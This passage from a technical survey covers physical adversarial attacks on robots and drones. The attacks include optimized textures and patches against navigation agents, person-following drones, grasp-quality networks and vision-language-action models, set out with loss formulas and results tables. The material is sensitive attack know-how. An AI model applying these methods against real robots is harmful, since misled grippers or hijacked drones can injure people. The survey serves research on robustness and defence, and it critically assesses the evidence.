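2. Run the complete system with no pattern, with an unoptimized pattern and with the attack, from several starting positions. At every frame, record the model's output, the tracked objects, the planned path, any rule that takes over, the final commands and the car's position.
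3. Find the last stage at which the attacked run differs from the normal one. If the model's output never changed, the run gives no information about the safeguards. If the output changed but the commands did not, a later stage absorbed the error.
4. Switch off the suspected safeguard and repeat the runs both with and without the attack, because the car may drive badly without that safeguard even on a clean road.
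5. Feed false outputs of different sizes and durations directly into the software after the model. If the car follows a large, steady error but not the patch, the patch was too weak or too brief, and a stronger one might succeed.
6. Optimize a new attack against the whole system, including its rules. Test separately what happens when the information those rules rely on, such as the GPS position, is wrong.
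7. Report the model's error rate and the rate of harmful outcomes side by side, each with its rate for the unoptimized pattern, and state the speed, braking limit and tracker settings.

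## Altered objects and textures against navigating robots and drones

A robot searching a house chooses where to go, and therefore what its camera will see next, whereas a car passes a billboard once on a route largely fixed by the road. The robot can approach an altered object from another side, come back for a second look, or rely on a map of what it saw earlier. Researchers have tested attacks on indoor robots almost entirely in simulation. The flight tests described below involve drones that follow people.

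### Three tasks and their scores

In object-goal navigation, a robot has to find an object, such as a television, in an unfamiliar building. In vision-and-language navigation, it follows written or spoken directions. In embodied question answering, it moves through a house to answer a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?"

A run ends when the robot issues a stop command or runs out of steps. In a search for an object, success can mean that the object is in view and within 1.5 metres, the definition that Wang, Hu and Mu (2025) give in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*. Route-following tests often allow three metres. The success rate ignores detours, so researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

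SPL = (1/M) · Σ_k s_k · d_k / max(d_k, p_k)

M is the number of runs, and s_k is 1 if run k succeeds and 0 if it fails. The shortest path has length d_k, and the path the robot took has length p_k. A robot that travels 20 metres to reach a television 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that run. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, which can fall even if no run fails.

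### Retexturing the objects a robot relied on

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) attacked agents that answer questions about simulated houses. The main target was PACMAN, an agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The attacker had PACMAN's weights and could recolour furniture and other objects.

The attack first looks for the recent views that mattered most to the agent's answer. For each view, it calculates how strongly the probability of the correct answer, P, depends on the image features in that view, which gives a weight w_k. It keeps the three views with the highest weights and changes every object in them. The texture φ_m of object m changes in the direction

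−Σ_k 1_(m,k) · w_k · ∂P/∂φ_m

where 1_(m,k) is 1 if the object appears in view k and 0 otherwise. An object that appears in several important views therefore changes most. The optimizer also averages over five camera positions around each object, and no pixel in the rendered image may change by more than 32 of 255 brightness levels.

The table gives the percentage of questions that PACMAN answered correctly. MeshAdv, an older attack on three-dimensional objects, does not use the history of views.

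| Starting distance from target | No attack | MeshAdv | Spatiotemporal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 50.2 | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| 30 steps | 44.2 | 15.3 | 4.3 |
| 50 steps | 39.9 | 13.1 | 3.4 |

MeshAdv alone produced about three-quarters of the drop, so using the history helped but was not essential. Some of the damage may come from disturbing the scene in any way, even randomly. On a separate set of 110 questions, PACMAN answered 22.1 percent correctly with random noise and 5.7 percent under attack.

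Changing the surrounding objects mattered most for questions about location and arrangement. The agent still answered 28.5 percent of these questions correctly when the attack changed only one object, compared with 4.7 percent when it also changed the surrounding objects. For questions about colour, the figures were 9.9 and 3.6 percent. The textures kept most of their effect when the agent started elsewhere in the house, and its accuracy was between 7 and 8 percent.

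For navigation, Liu and colleagues optimized the textures to make the agent stop. Starting 50 steps from its target, PACMAN normally finished 1.86 metres closer, but under attack it finished only 0.10 metres closer. The same textures stopped an agent with no memory, which normally finished 1.51 metres closer but under attack ended 0.02 metres farther away. An attack can therefore succeed without corrupting any memory, although this comparison doesn't show whether memory makes an agent safer.

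All of these tests took place in simulation. The textures were less effective when the simulator's ordinary renderer drew them instead of the differentiable one used to optimize them.

### Hiding the object from a robot that can look again

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) put a patch on the object the robot was looking for. The robot used PEANUT, a navigation program that marks detected objects on a map and predicts where the target might be. The attacker had the weights of PEANUT's object detector, Mask R-CNN, which was trained on labelled images.

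The researchers placed simulated cameras in circles around the object and kept the views in which the detector recognized it. They optimized the patch's colours to make the detector fail in these views, then adjusted the patch's opacity to blend it into the object. Optimizing colour and opacity together could have produced strong colours with a conspicuous opacity mask. They tested the patches in HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings, and compared them with the full-coverage textures of the 2020 attack.

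The results for a television show how little a detection score can reveal about navigation.

| Television | Views in which the detector missed it (%) | Runs in which the robot found it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.0 | 100 |
| Full-coverage texture | 85.1 | 100 |
| Optimized patch | 98.3 | 60 |

A robot may need to recognize its target only once, so the attacker faces the same difficulty as with a car that remembers stop signs. If misses were independent, ten views would give the robot an 80 percent chance of at least one detection with the full-coverage texture. With the patch, the chance would be only 16 percent after ten views but 58 percent after 50. Real misses probably cluster, so the robot may need to move a long way before another view helps. Some defences move the camera for this reason.

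A map makes a good view more useful, because the robot can keep heading for a television marked on it after the detector loses sight of the television. The map could also preserve a false detection. With the patch on the television, the robot often still found it, but by a much longer route. SPL fell from 63.0 to 14.8, and the average efficiency of the successful runs fell from 63 to about 25 percent.

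Across six kinds of object, the robot's average success rate was 94.9 percent without an attack, 84.4 percent with full-coverage textures and 72.5 percent with patches. The texture worked better than the patch on a plant, where it cut the success rate from 93.8 to 37.5 percent and the patch cut it to 62.5 percent. The plant accounts for 90 percent of the texture's average effect. On a bed, neither attack changed the success rate, although the patch lengthened the robot's path.

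These percentages probably rest on few runs. Chen and colleagues report running 100 episodes per object, but 93.75 percent cannot come from 100 episodes, though it would fit 15 successes in 16. The television's 60 percent could be as few as three successes in five. The detection rates all fit 121 views, but Chen and colleagues describe testing on 100 unseen views, so the count may include the views used for optimization.

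A random pattern hid the television in 29.8 percent of views, which is good evidence that optimization caused most of the detector's failures. The navigation tests had no random patch. They were also not a proper test of the blended version, because the simulator cannot draw transparent materials and made the patch more visible. At a starting opacity of 20 percent, an optimized texture hid the television in only 22.3 percent of views, about the same as a random one. The researchers suggest printing the patch on transparent film but did no physical tests.

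### Diverting an agent that follows instructions

Hiding an object can make a robot's search fail, but it doesn't determine where the robot goes. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to make an agent stop beside an altered object or continue to a destination the attacker chose. They attacked HAMT, an agent that combines its instruction with a history of past views and moves. Its training included supervised and reinforcement learning.

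The simulated agent moves between fixed positions in scanned buildings and receives a panorama at each one, so it has less freedom to look around than a real robot. The attacker had HAMT's weights and a 3D model of the building, and could recolour one large object, such as a sofa or cabinet. The texture had to work with instructions and approach routes that were not used to optimize it.

The table gives percentages of test runs on two sets of instructions, R2R and the longer RxR. The first row comes from textures optimized to stop the agent, and the others from textures optimized to redirect it.

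| Outcome | R2R, unaltered | R2R, attacked | RxR, unaltered | RxR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped beside the object | 0.98 | 75.98 | 14.17 | 25.20 |
| Finished at the attacker's destination | 3.66 | 21.61 | 5.51 | 20.47 |
| Reached the attacker's destination at any point | 11.36 | 38.46 | 35.43 | 78.74 |
| Finished at the user's destination | 82.42 | 53.85 | 59.06 | 25.59 |

On RxR, the agent often reached the attacker's destination but kept going. Yang and colleagues suggest that HAMT had learned to take longer routes and so tended not to stop early.

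The stopping result on R2R is strong evidence that the attack can control the agent, since an arbitrary texture is unlikely to make an agent stop at one chosen place three-quarters of the time. The drop in normal navigation success is harder to interpret without a test of random textures. The researchers also moved the agent along the correct route until it reached the object, so the percentages don't account for the chance that the agent would never have reached the object on its own.

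HAMT's memory lets an altered object influence later decisions, but one remembered view seems to have little effect. In a smaller test, 4.1 percent of runs ended at the attacker's destination when the optimizer rendered only the view beside the object, and 19.1 percent did when it also rendered the views from the next two positions. The object probably had to keep misleading the agent as the agent moved away. Larger objects worked better, but whether the instruction mentioned the object made no measurable difference.

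### Agents built on large models

Newer agents can use a general-purpose vision-language model to choose each move. *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) attacked one such agent, MapGPT, which needs no navigation training, and also attacked HAMT. The attack adds the same smooth noise to every frame of a run. The noise looks like haze or dust on a lens, but adding it requires access to the input tensor. The attacker also needs the probability of each action and the agent's final distance from its goal, but not the weights.

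The table shows how often each disturbance caused failure on simulated routes that the agent had completed without it.

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch, position optimized | 38.7 | 17.8 | 27.4 |
| Gaussian noise, strength optimized | 19.1 | 58.8 | 76.9 |
| Smooth noise, pattern optimized | 49.7 | 66.0 | 87.3 |

MapGPT performed fairly well when a black square hid part of the image but badly when noise covered all of it, while HAMT showed the opposite pattern. Vulnerability to image-wide noise is therefore poor evidence that a printed patch would work. The comparison also doesn't show how MapGPT would respond to an optimized patch, because the black square could only block its view.

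The search could try up to 200 noise patterns on each route, and Li and Jiang report no repeated runs without noise. Some of MapGPT's failures could therefore have happened by chance and been picked out by the search.

Changing the room lighting is a more practical way to alter the whole image. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, 2025) presents a black-box attack that either holds the lighting at one level throughout a run or switches lights on and off at critical moments. The attack raised failure rates for two instruction-following models.

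An attacker can also use misleading signs with readable instructions, which a large vision-language model may treat as commands. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on agents for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. The attack exploits the model's ability to read, so a patch of meaningless colours would not test the same weakness.

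### Drones that follow people

A drone that follows someone keeps adjusting its viewpoint, which an attacker can exploit. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) attacked a small drone that uses the neural network PULP-Frontnet to estimate a person's position and conventional control code to keep that person in the centre of the image. The attacker had the network's weights and a second drone carrying printed patches.

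The optimizer adjusted the patches and their positions in the image to make the network detect a person at a chosen place. During flight, the attacking drone selected the patch and position predicted to move the victim closest to the desired path. An earlier version, *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), optimized one patch for several positions. Several patches give the attacker more control because the attacking drone can turn to show a different one.

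The real flights provide weak evidence of such control. The victim drone's average distance from the attacker's chosen path was 0.57 metres when the victim followed only a person, 0.47 metres with only the attacking drone present, and 0.34 metres with both. But the path extended only half a metre to either side of its centre, so a drone hovering at the centre would never have been more than half a metre away. In the last test, the person also distracted the victim and happened to walk in a way that reduced the error. The researchers report no flight with a blank or random sheet.

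*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses a patterned umbrella to pull a drone closer to the person it is following. The attack exploits drones that judge distance from the size of a box drawn around the person. If the pattern makes the tracker draw the box around a smaller area, the person seems farther away and the drone approaches. If the box shrinks to half its proper width, a drone 12 metres away moves to about 6 metres, where the smaller area looks as wide as the person did at first.

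A pattern that attracts the tracker's box to an area of fixed size can't draw the drone all the way in. Xie and colleagues therefore optimized some patterns to attract the box to smaller and smaller areas as the camera approached. They tested the printed umbrellas against trackers whose weights they had, but a person carried the drone forward by hand instead of letting it fly. From seven starting distances, the two patterns optimized this way brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the four ordinary patterns never did. The reported 100 percent success at reaching 9 metres is much less meaningful because the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some runs began within 9 metres.

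The researchers then tested three commercial drones, whose tracking models they did not know, in ten flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 started about 2 metres away. The Neo came within half a metre in six flights and the X1 in eight. In a separate demonstration, the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun.

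Only one of the printed patterns, an ordinary one that resembled a standing person, worked on the commercial drones. Screen recordings from the Mini 4 Pro show the tracking box locking onto part of the umbrella, so the attack affected the tracker. But crouching behind the umbrella also increased success, and the researchers report no commercial flights with a plain umbrella or a photograph of a person. On recorded video, a photograph had scored slightly higher than the human-shaped pattern, 46.3 to 42.0 percent, against the tracker used to optimize the pattern. The flights show that a printed umbrella can draw in a commercial drone, but not that the pattern had to be adversarial.

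## Shapes and patterns that defeat robotic grasping

A gripper that is one centimetre off may hit the object it is meant to pick up, whereas a drone can be half a metre off course and still follow a person. An attacker can exploit the gripper's narrow margin for error with either a shape or a pattern. An awkwardly shaped object can slip out of the gripper however well the robot sees it, while a printed pattern can mislead the robot about an ordinary object that it could easily hold. The pattern is an observation attack, but the shape is one only if the robot also overestimates how well it can grip the object, because a robot that correctly judges an object to be slippery has not been deceived.

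### How a network chooses a grasp

Many robots use a grasp-quality network, which predicts how well a proposed grasp will hold. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) describes one for a gripper with two parallel jaws. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, and the software finds several hundred pairs of points where the jaws could press towards each other. The network Q scores each candidate grasp g using the depth image o, and the robot carries out the best one:

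g* = argmax_g Q(o, g)

The network learned from 6.7 million sets of surface points, based on 1,500 object models. Its training scores came from a physical calculation. A finger that presses on a surface with force f_⊥ can resist a sideways force f_t only up to

‖f_t‖ ≤ μ · ‖f_⊥‖

where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.6, the finger slips if the surface tilts more than about 31 degrees from facing it squarely. The calculation combines the forces and torques that both fingers can apply, and the grasp's quality is the smallest disturbance that could overcome them.

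A second design, GG-CNN, works without a list of candidates. For every pixel in a depth image, it predicts the quality of a grasp centred there and the rotation and width of the gripper. It was trained on images in which people had marked good and bad grasps.

Both networks choose a target and leave the movement to conventional software. If the robot decides from a single image, it cannot correct a mistake before the gripper closes. A policy that outputs motion directly keeps receiving new images, so it can correct a mistake or make it worse.

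An attack on a grasp-quality network has to change which grasp scores highest. If a pattern lowers every score by the same amount, the robot still chooses the same grasp, unless it rejects grasps below a minimum score.

### From a few pixels to a missed grasp

Suppose a gripper opens to 75 millimetres and has to pick up a box 60 millimetres wide. If the gripper is perfectly centred, each finger has 7.5 millimetres of clearance. The camera is half a metre above the box and has a focal length of 600 pixels. If an attack shifts the predicted centre by Δu pixels, the gripper moves by

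ΔX = Z · Δu / f = 500 mm · Δu / 600

or about 0.83 millimetres per pixel. A shift of nine pixels uses up the clearance. At ten pixels the gripper is 8.3 millimetres off, and one finger comes down on top of the box. The robot may still recognize the box perfectly well. *VLAGuard* (2026) makes the same point about manipulation in general: a task can fail because the robot has lost the exact coordinates it needs for the grasp, even if it still knows what the object is.

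Errors in height can also make a grasp fail. If the fingertips close h millimetres above the middle of a ball with radius r, they press on a surface that tilts by an angle θ, where sin θ = h / r. For a ball 60 millimetres across and μ = 0.6, the tilt reaches the 31-degree limit at a height of about 15 millimetres. A gripper that closes any higher squeezes the ball out of its grip.

### Shapes that are hard to hold

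Some shapes defeat a grasping network even though nobody designed them to. In *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset for diversity and reproducibility*, Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020) used an evolutionary search to generate 2,331 objects that range from simple to complex and from easy to hard to grasp. They measured difficulty with a physical calculation like the one above, rather than by any network's mistakes. They printed 49 of the objects, and a robot using GG-CNN tried to pick up each one 20 times. It succeeded in 58 percent of attempts overall, 69 percent for the seven easiest objects and 40 percent for the seven hardest.

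Much of that decline probably reflects real physical difficulty. But the robot also did badly on several simple objects, and Morrison and colleagues traced these failures to GG-CNN. Its method of setting the gripper's height made grasps too shallow, especially on round objects such as the ball. The robot also gripped one long object across its sloping sides, although the flat ends would have given a stable hold. The researchers think this happened because people had mostly chosen grasps across the long objects in the training images. An attacker who knew about these errors could exploit them with an ordinary-looking object.

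*Adversarial Grasp Objects* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) altered shapes deliberately. Two of its methods moved the corners of opposite faces, and a third used a neural network to generate new shapes. Moving corners at random reduced graspability by 32 percent for intersecting cylinders, 12 percent for intersecting prisms and 32 percent for bottles. The neural network reduced it by 22, 36 and 17 percent, respectively. These figures come from the reliability measure of an earlier grasp planner, Dex-Net 1.0. A planner that used this measure and knew the true shape would recognize that the objects were hard to grip, so the reductions do not measure how well the shapes deceive a planner.

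The physical tests are more revealing. Low (2019), reposting an article from IEEE Spectrum, reports that the planner predicted its chosen grasps on altered cubes and cuboctahedra (solids with eight triangular and six square faces) would succeed every time, but only 13 percent did. The planner worked from the object in simulation, so its error may have come from its model of contact rather than from a misleading image. The fingers also touched the objects only at points, so interpreting the result requires knowing how well they gripped ordinary cubes.

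*AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) targets the physics of a particular grasp. The researchers deformed 20 objects in simulation to increase gravity's turning force on the gripper and tilt the surfaces under its fingers. For two-fingered grasps, combining both changes raised the force needed to lift a one-kilogram object in 14 cases but lowered it in the other six. They then printed a soup can and a lotion bottle and added lead to bring each to one kilogram. A real gripper lifted the originals and dropped the altered ones.

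The choice of gripping force probably mattered in those two tests. In simulation, the can needed 16.2 newtons before the attack and 32.0 after it, and the bottle needed 27.9 and 32.8. The researchers used 20 newtons for the can and 30 for the bottle, each between the two simulated values. A firmer grip might have lifted the altered objects as well. The attack also assumed a fixed grasp, but a robot that looked at the new shape could choose a different grasp.

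*AdvGrasp* contains some evidence of misprediction. The network PointNetGPD rates grasps by the local shape of the surface, so it cannot take proper account of weight far from the fingers. It failed to identify many of the grasps on altered objects that went wrong in simulation. But networks also make such mistakes without an attack. In one unaltered scene, a grasp that the network GraspNet rated highly failed and one that it rated poorly succeeded. A tester should therefore compare the predicted and actual success rates for both the original and the altered object, because only an increase in the gap between predicted and actual success is evidence of deception.

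Grasping researchers often use "adversarial" for any difficult shape, which can be misleading here. *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018) applies the term to eight printed objects with curved and sloping surfaces, and *A Multi-Level Similarity Approach for Single-View Object Grasping* (2025) applies it to a headphone, an adapter cable and a camera gimbal. The 2025 method, which searches a database for similar objects, succeeded in 90 percent of its attempts on these three items, compared with 40 percent for GraspNet. This result shows progress on unfamiliar shapes but provides little evidence about robustness to an attacker.

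### Patterns that mislead the robot about an ordinary object

In *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks*, Alharthi and Brandão (2024) attacked the network's grasp scores. According to *AdvGrasp*, they lowered these scores by changing the brightness of a single pixel or by placing a barely visible ball in the scene. The pixel change requires access to the input tensor, but anyone near the robot could place the ball. A ball is also better suited than a flat print to attacking networks that use only depth, since a print hardly changes a depth image if the camera measures distance correctly. *AdvGrasp* objects that a lower score does not necessarily make the physical grasp fail, and it may not even change which grasp the robot chooses.

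Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, tested a printed patch on a complete robot, an arm that took a card from a person's hand. The arm followed the card's centre, which was located by an object detector trained to recognize cards rather than by a grasp-quality network. The gripper closed once the centre had stayed still for two seconds. The attacker knew the detector's weights and this rule, and could stick a patch on the card. The researchers optimized the patch on 50 photographs to make the detector miss the card and, in the targeted version, mistake the hand for a card.

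With the targeted patch, the gripper hit the hand in 5 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 49 percent. The untargeted patch succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, where success apparently meant any failure to grip the card. Jia and colleagues report a combined success rate of 57.5 percent, which is hard to interpret because it mixes blows to the hand with less dangerous failures.

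The two-second rule made it harder to direct the gripper to the hand, because the false position had to stay still. But it made the robot easier to disable, because the patch often made the predicted centre jump about. The gripper then failed to take the card even when the detector had drawn the correct box around it.

The tests on photographs are weaker evidence. The researchers counted any shift in the predicted centre as a success, and the smallest shift was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide. By that standard, the untargeted patch succeeded on all 30 test images. The average shift of 445 pixels is also misleading, because the software reported a position in the corner of the image whenever the detector found no card. They report no trials with a plain sticker, which could have interfered with detection by covering part of the card. But a plain sticker is unlikely to make a detector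 mistake a hand for a card, so the five blows to the hand are better evidence that the optimization worked.

Researchers have since used similar patterns to protect people. Grasping networks tend to treat a human hand and the objects beside it as things to pick up. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses an optimized pattern to lower the grasp scores of objects near a hand, so that the robot reaches for something else. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026) extends this to networks that use both colour and depth images, which is harder because the two have different statistics and one can dominate the optimization.

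### Policies that output the motion

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) attacked diffusion policies that had learned from human demonstrations to control the arm throughout a task. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and, guided by the camera images, removes noise in many steps until the numbers form a short sequence of movements.

Computing gradients through every step is slow, so the researchers attacked the individual steps. They added known noise ε to a good movement τ and looked for a patch that would make the network misjudge that noise:

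max_p E[‖ε_θ(τ + ε, k, I_p) − ε‖²]

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, k is the step and I_p is the camera image containing patch p. In a separate test that altered the whole image, this approach took less than two seconds per attack, while computing gradients through the full process took about 70 seconds.

The patch filled about 5 percent of the image. For the tests, the researchers made it the surface of a thin box, which they put at random places on a simulated table. The results table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which the policy completed its task. Each task has two policies with different network designs.

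| Task | Network | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | Convolutional | 98 | 90 | 16 |
| Move a can | Transformer | 92 | 94 | 44 |
| Lift a block | Convolutional | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lift a block | Transformer | 100 | 90 | 82 |
| Put a nut on a peg | Convolutional | 94 | 80 | 72 |
| Put a nut on a peg | Transformer | 92 | 54 | 34 |
| Hang up a tool | Convolutional | 80 | 56 | 48 |
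| Hang up a tool | Transformer | 86 | 12 | 2 |

Only the results for the can are clear evidence that optimization made the patch more harmful. On the tool-hanging task, the transformer lost 84 points with the optimized patch, but it lost 74 with a random one. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so differences of 8 or 10 points could easily be due to chance, and the 20-point difference for the nut is borderline.

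The random patch did the most damage in the two tasks that require the robot to fit one part onto another, perhaps because they leave less room for error. The need for precision can't be the whole explanation, since the two policies for hanging up a tool reacted very differently to the same kind of patch. All these tests took place in simulation.

Attackers have since moved from small policies like these to vision-language-action models, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes. Printed patches from *One Patch, Many Policies* also disrupted a real robot.

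### Blocking the arm without deceiving it

An attacker can also stop a robot from grasping by putting something in its way. A motion planner is software that looks for a collision-free path for the arm to its target. Many planners start with a rough path and improve it step by step. Vemprala and Kapoor, in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, showed that changes to the surroundings can make this process fail or take much longer. Researchers at King's College London also studied such physical attacks in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024).

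*Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) deals with tasks in which the gripper may end up anywhere within a tolerance. Blocking one exact position is not enough, so the attack places obstacles to cover the whole region of acceptable positions. It does not need to query the planner, and the researchers tested it in simulation and on real robots.

If an obstacle blocks every path and the sensors detect it correctly, the planner is right to find no path, and there is no observation attack. But an obstacle that hides part of the scene may cause the planner to send the arm into something the camera could not see. A tester can distinguish these cases by giving the planner a correct map of the scene. If the planner still finds no path, the obstacle physically blocks the arm, but if it now finds a safe one, the original failure came from perception. A tester can check a suspicious object the same way,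 by giving the grasp planner the object's true shape and seeing whether it now chooses a grasp that holds.

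## Patches and textures against vision-language-action robots

A grasp-quality network only chooses where the gripper should close, whereas a VLA controls the arm throughout a task and can do many different tasks depending on its instructions. One printed pattern could therefore disrupt many tasks. It might also work on robots whose software the attacker has never seen, because developers often build on the same few public models.

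### From an image and an instruction to a movement

OpenVLA calculates an action a in four stages, which *When Robots Obey the Patch* summarizes as

a = f_act(f_llm([f_prj(f_v(x)), tok(c)]))

Here x is the camera image and c is the instruction. The vision encoder f_v divides the image into small squares and describes each with a list of numbers. The projector f_prj converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. tok(c) splits the instruction into words and parts of words. The language model f_llm processes the squares and words together. Its attention weights determine how much each word draws on each square, so the word "bowl" can draw on the squares that show a bowl. The action head f_act turns the language model's output into a movement.

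OpenVLA generates the seven numbers of an action one after another, as a language model generates words. Two other VLAs, π0 and its successor π0.5, generate a whole sequence of movements at once, starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step. A wrong prediction can therefore affect several movements before the robot uses a new image. In *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai et al., 2026), π0.5 carried out five movements before each new prediction.

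Most of the attacks below were tested on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tasks. The examples and step limits come from Wang and colleagues.

| Suite | What differs between tasks | Example | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the objects are | Put the bowl that stands between the plate and the ramekin on the plate | 220 |
| Object | Which object to move | Put the alphabet soup in the basket | 280 |
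| Goal | What to do with the same objects | Open the middle drawer | 300 |
| Long | Objects, layouts and goals, often with several stages | Put the book in the back compartment of the caddy | 520 |

### Patches made with the model's weights

The patches that Wang, Han and colleagues introduced in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) require the model's weights. One kind of patch pushes the predicted movement as far as possible from the correct one. A targeted patch makes the model choose particular values for some of the seven numbers by minimizing

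L = −(1/|J|) · Σ_(j in J) log p(z*_j | x, c)

J is the set of numbers the attacker wants to control, z*_j is the attacker's target bin for number j, and p is the probability the model gives that bin. The loss is about 5.5 if all 256 bins are equally likely and about 0.1 if the model gives the target bin a probability of 90 percent.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* includes a later test of these patches on OpenVLA. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks completed.

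| Patch | Optimized on simulated scenes | Optimized on recordings of real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Random noise | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Targeted, average of several versions | 6.9 | 30.3 |
| Largest error in the three position values | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Random noise lowered performance by less than five points, so optimizing the patch caused nearly all the damage. The "physical" label on the last column refers only to the data used to make the patch. All the tests in the table took place in simulation.

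### Patches for models the attacker can't inspect

An attacker without the robot's weights can optimize a patch on a public model and hope that it also works on the robot. To make this more likely, *When Robots Obey the Patch* introduced UPA-RFAS in November 2025. This method changes the output of the vision encoder and projector as much as possible, rather than aiming for a wrong movement. It also draws the attention of important instruction words to the patch, and makes the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left" but differ from the actual instruction.

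The researchers optimized the patches on OpenVLA and tested them on π0 and on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with 100 runs per suite. "Best earlier patch" means the most harmful of the 2024 patches.

| Tested model | No patch | Best earlier patch, simulated data | UPA-RFAS, simulated data | Best earlier patch, real data | UPA-RFAS, real data |
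|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 | 65 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97 | 60.75 | 43.5 | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92 | 88.5 | 86 | 89 | 83.5 |

UPA-RFAS transferred well to models derived from OpenVLA but had little effect on π0. The comparison does not include a random patch, so part of the small drop on π0 may be what any pattern placed in view would cause.

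Most of the patch's effect came from changing the encoder's output. When the researchers removed the loss term for this, the suite-specific models' success rate rose from 61.5 to 85.75 percent. Removing only the attention term gave 62.5 percent, and removing only the term about phrases gave 63.5 percent. Differences that small could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that redirecting attention made the patch more harmful.

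Patch size mattered much more. The models completed 79.75 percent of their tasks when the patch covered 3 percent of the image, but only 20.75 percent when it covered 10 percent. Attacks can therefore be compared meaningfully only when their patches are the same size.

### Patches made from the start of a movement

The partial-observation attack by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that made the 2024 patches) needs only the first frames of a run and internal information from the model, such as its attention maps.

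The attack first finds the 42-by-42-pixel square in the last observed frame to which the instruction's words attend most. It then optimizes the pattern in that square to move the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. To choose how to bend the path, the attack extends the observed path in 100 random directions and finds the direction that adds the sharpest bend. It then rewards the pattern for turning the arm that way.

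OpenVLA failed an average of 58.7 percent of its runs with 10 observed frames and 81.0 percent with 30, with 1,000 runs per suite. In other studies, OpenVLA failed about 24 percent of runs without a patch. Removing the attention term lowered the 30-frame failure rate to about 64 percent, and removing the path term lowered it to about 67 percent. The full attack also caused another VLA, Hume, to fail in about 84 percent of runs.

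The timing in these simulations favours the attacker. The patch appears in the same run, immediately after the last observed frame, even though computing it took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card. An attacker who had to print the patch would more plausibly use it on later runs of the same task, when the objects may have moved.

### Ordinary-looking patches that impose an action

The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026) tries to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still, with a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. It adds some noise to an ordinary picture, then removes the noise in 200 steps using a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. After each step, it changes the picture slightly to bring the robot's predicted action closer to the chosen one. It also keeps pulling the picture towards what the diffusion model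 would have produced without these changes, so that the patch still looks natural.

With the model's weights, the program can calculate each change directly. Without them, it tries K random variations ε_k of the picture's compressed form, reads the robot's predicted actions, and estimates the gradient as

g = (c/K) · Σ_k (L_k − b) · ε_k

L_k is the distance between the predicted and chosen actions for variation k, b is a reference value such as the average distance, and c depends on the noise level. The program then moves in the direction of −g, towards variations with distances below b.

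The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks that OpenVLA failed. The patches in the last two columns came from simulated scenes, and the black-box attack used 2,048 queries per update.

| Suite | No patch | Ordinary picture | Attack with weights | Attack with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Object | 11.6 | 38 | 100 | 96 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 26 | 100 | 68 |
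| Long | 46.3 | 67 | 100 | 80 |

On Long, the failure rate was only 13 points higher with the black-box patch than with an ordinary picture. When the researchers optimized the patch on recordings of real robots instead, the difference was 7 points. The attack worked better on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates its movements as tokens. π0-FAST failed every task under the attack with either kind of access, but failed only 20.8 percent of tasks with an ordinary picture.

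These rates count any failure, but the paper also reports high attack precision.

### Textures on the objects the robot handles

Some attackers might be able to repaint or replace an object but not leave a sheet on the table. An altered surface stays in view as the robot approaches the object, and it moves with the object when the robot picks it up. *Tex3D* (Chen et al., April 2026) optimized such surfaces using the model's weights and a differentiable renderer.

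To find the critical frames, the program uses a pretrained image network that turns each frame into a list of features f_t. From these it calculates a speed and a change of speed:

v_t = ‖f_(t+1) − f_(t−1)‖ / 2

α_t = |v_t − v_(t−1)|

It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the whole movement and takes the larger of the two as the frame's score s_t. The weight is then

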